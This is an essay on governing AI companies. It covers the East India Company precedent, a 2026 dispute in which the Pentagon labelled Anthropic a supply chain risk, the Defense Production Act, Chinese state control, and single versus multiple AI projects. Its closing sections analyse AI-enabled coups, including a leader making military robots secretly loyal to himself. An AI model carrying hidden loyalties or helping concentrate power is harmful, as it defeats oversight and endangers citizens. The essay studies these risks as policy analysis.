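Parliament could have moved faster to control the East India Company. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill, backed by the minister Charles James Fox, to put the company under seven named commissioners. Opponents objected that Fox's allies would gain thousands of jobs to hand out and could keep that influence even after losing office. The House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from the king. An act passed in 1784 left most appointments with the company's directors, which kept that patronage away from ministers.

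The East India Company's directors kept the power to recall the governor-general, and in 1844, sixty years after ministers had gained the power to direct them, they recalled Lord Ellenborough against the government's wishes. Their rule ended 93 years after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and only after a huge rebellion that began among the company's own Indian soldiers in 1857.

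Parliament's best means of controlling the East India Company was the company's charter, which came up for renewal every twenty years from 1793. An AI company's charter normally has no expiry date, so its leaders don't need a legislature's permission to keep operating.

The East India Company's history is good evidence that a state can regain control of a company with an army, but only if the state remains stronger. Britain had its own army and navy, and the company depended on legal privileges that Britain granted. An AI company has no army, but its capabilities could change much faster than the East India Company's did. The transfer of the company's rule to the British state in 1858 did not give power to Indians, who could not vote out the British cabinet or, before that, the company's directors.

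### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change its terms, and Anthropic refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

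These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract the department signed include an "any lawful use" clause.

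Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

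Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some agencies had six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

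On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the dispute. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that figure.

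### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin, in California, suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment.

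Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, because the company had not shown that he clearly had.

The other law, section 4713 of title 41, defines risk more broadly, to include the possibility that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard this case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war.

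On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

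Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction between open restrictions and secret sabotage is persuasive, because only a buyer who knows about a restriction can choose to go elsewhere. But the majority feared that Anthropic might later change Claude's design without telling the department, which an honest record does not rule out.

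Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and to bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but not to enforce Hegseth's boycott of the company's other business. Lin's ruling still prevents most of the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's wider ban.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case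 because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 in which smaller panels sided with the executive.

### What the government could and could not force

The government's quickest way to put pressure on Anthropic was to frighten its customers, which required no new law. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the armed forces, might have given in before a court could help.

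Anthropic could hold out because it had many other customers and a product that officials still wanted. During the dispute, the government discussed using Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic listed in November at almost $2 trillion, according to a question Michael was asked on CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael replied that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". CNBC had reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

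Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the state of military AI, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The company could keep its own model out of a surveillance programme but could not prevent the programme. Preventing it would require all the leading companies to refuse, and their leaders have strong commercial reasons to agree.

Trump and Hegseth saw an unelected company trying to dictate to an elected government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

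He is right that armed forces need to know whether a system will work. That need justifies changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not threatening the company's unrelated business. A company's refusal is also one of the few obstacles to a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens. "All lawful uses" offers those citizens little protection if the law is out of date or the officials involved decide what it means.

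The D.C. Circuit's ruling could weaken a safeguard against coups. Forethought recommends that companies put rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. It thinks a leader acting alone would find it hard to remove these rules if the technology itself enforced them. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat such a built-in refusal as a reason to exclude the supplier. The armed forces might then buy only from companies whose models never refuse a request.

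Anthropic's restraint also depends on its leaders. No law required Amodei to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and a successor could accept them. The founders' votes would protect either decision from shareholders who disagreed.

### Legal tools for a takeover

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, which was to invoke the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew it periodically. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them ahead of other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, which could plausibly include computing power.

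It is much less clear that he could use the act to force Anthropic to supply a model without restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or wants something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, and that it has never sold a version of Claude trained for autonomous warfare. The government could reply that a policy Anthropic negotiates with each large customer is not a regular term, and no court has settled the point.

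The act does not let the government take over a company. The original version allowed it to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A president who tried to do so without Congress's approval would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised him to do so.

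Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, which for Anthropic could mean well over $1 trillion. The government could instead buy shares, as it did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. That would not give it control of Anthropic, because even if it bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, it would have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The arrangements that entrench founders against investors therefore also protect them from a government that tries to gain control by buying shares.

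A government takeover could also fail in practice. The Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts, so a president could not use it to stop a company's researchers from leaving. If they resigned together, the government would have the model weights and the data centres but few people able to build the next model. Automating the researchers' work would weaken this obstacle, just as it weakens employees' leverage over a chief executive.

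The administration has created a new body to deal with the AI companies. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Five days earlier, Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the voluntary White House accord. The appointment does not give Clayton the power to seize a company or enforce the accord. To do either, the president would have to use powers he already has or obtain new ones from Congress.

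The Force could still have considerable influence because companies that want contracts, clearances or lenient regulation have reason to cooperate. Clayton's other job makes that influence harder to judge. He leads the agencies best placed to understand foreign threats to AI companies, but those agencies also want to use the companies' most capable systems, possibly before anyone else can.

### How the Chinese state influences its AI companies

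The Chinese state can influence private AI companies without owning them. Company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The state can also buy tiny stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

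In practice, the state's control extends far beyond the shares it owns. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from more than 50% to about 6%. Ma lost control after a conflict with the state even though no shareholder could outvote him, so supervoting shares would not have protected him.

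China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register many public services and submit them to security assessments. They exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. Like many Western rules, the published rules therefore do not cover internal use, although officials can still question companies informally. The state may also limit people's ability to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

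The state's power over Chinese AI companies does not mean that officials run the laboratories. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, and DeepSeek has released the weights of many of its models, which no government can recall. The firmest conclusion is that China's Party leaders can remove a company's founder, while no independent court or competitive election can remove those leaders. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic got a judge to overturn much of what the president and his secretary of war had done.

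### One national project or several developers

Some people want the state to combine the leading AI efforts in a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that nobody should trust a private chief executive with so much power. He preferred a government chain of command restrained by courts, legislators and long-established institutions. A single project would also end the race between domestic companies, so its leaders could delay a dangerous model without losing to a domestic rival, though they would still face foreign ones.

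Forethought thinks the risk of an AI-enabled coup is significantly higher if only one project works at the frontier. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that nobody can use it for a coup. Rose Hadshar, a co-author, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on a podcast that she was sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, and worried about an international body that did all the work itself. She preferred a body modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The new body would contract with several competing developers.

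The disagreement depends partly on how well rivals restrain one another. Suppose that each project's leaders have an independent chance *p* of trying to seize power and a chance *s* of succeeding if they try. With *n* projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5% and a sole project's leaders would succeed in 80% of attempts, the risk is 4%. With five projects, five groups might try, but each would face four capable rivals.

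| Projects | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% |

With these invented numbers, five projects are safer than one only if rivalry reduces each attempt's chance of success to about 16% or less. In general, *n* projects are safer only if rivalry makes each attempt about *n* times less likely to succeed. Rivals with equally good AI might well reduce the chance that much, but rivals a year behind might not. The calculation also assumes that a government would choose leaders as trustworthy as a company's. Elections and Senate confirmation might produce more trustworthy ones, or the job might attract people who want power.

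Aschenbrenner's case for a single project is stronger on preventing theft and racing than on preventing the concentration of power. One site is easier to guard than five, and a president can order a single project to stop. But the institutions he relies on can restrain only what they know about. The American atomic energy programme stayed secret even after civilians took it over. Officials running a secret AI project would similarly brief only a few members of Congress and choose what to tell them, and there would be no domestic competitor whose engineers could recognise a false claim.

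Fox's opponents in 1783 accepted that the East India Company needed supervision, but feared that whoever supervised it would use its resources to stay in power. Contracts with several developers, overseen by people whom no single leader appoints, would address that fear better than a merger would. However, there would be more sites to guard, and it would be harder to stop all the developers at once.

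### When officials and company leaders act together

Officials and company leaders could also form an alliance, with officials providing armed force and the company providing the ability to train AI models. Company leaders attempting a coup alone would need many people's cooperation and would risk discovery. Officials could reduce both obstacles by classifying the project and forbidding employees to discuss it.

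In Hadshar's main scenario, power becomes concentrated without a coup, and possibly without any lawbreaking that courts could stop. She told Qureshi that AI companies, chip suppliers and their host governments might pull far ahead of everyone else, then use their advantage to strike deals and shape public opinion. Elections would continue, but biased AI systems run by technology companies would help to choose the candidates. Like some oil-rich autocracies, a government that drew most of its revenue from the AI industry would depend less on ordinary taxpayers and have less reason to listen to them.

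She concedes that almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are now powerful. They might still fail to resist if the change came quickly, if they did not notice it, or if their investments made them rich enough not to mind.

Such alliances might not last. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the stronger of two partners expels the weaker. A president could prosecute the chief executive once the army had its robots, and a chief executive who foresaw this would have a reason to make the robots secretly loyal to himself. Since the winner would keep the robots, their quarrel would not necessarily help anyone else.

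Regulation and defence contracts both require companies and governments to cooperate, so their cooperation is not evidence of a plot. It becomes more worrying when nobody outside the partnership can see its terms or match its capabilities. Hadshar therefore wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive branch, to have access to the best AI systems. Forethought would also bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

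Safeguards aimed at only the company or only the state can strengthen the other. Hadshar warns that audits for secret loyalties might move the danger from one group to another without reducing it. For example, an audit could prove that an army's robots contain no hidden loyalty to the company that made them. If those robots obey every order from the president, the audit would protect him from the company without reducing the risk he poses to everyone else.
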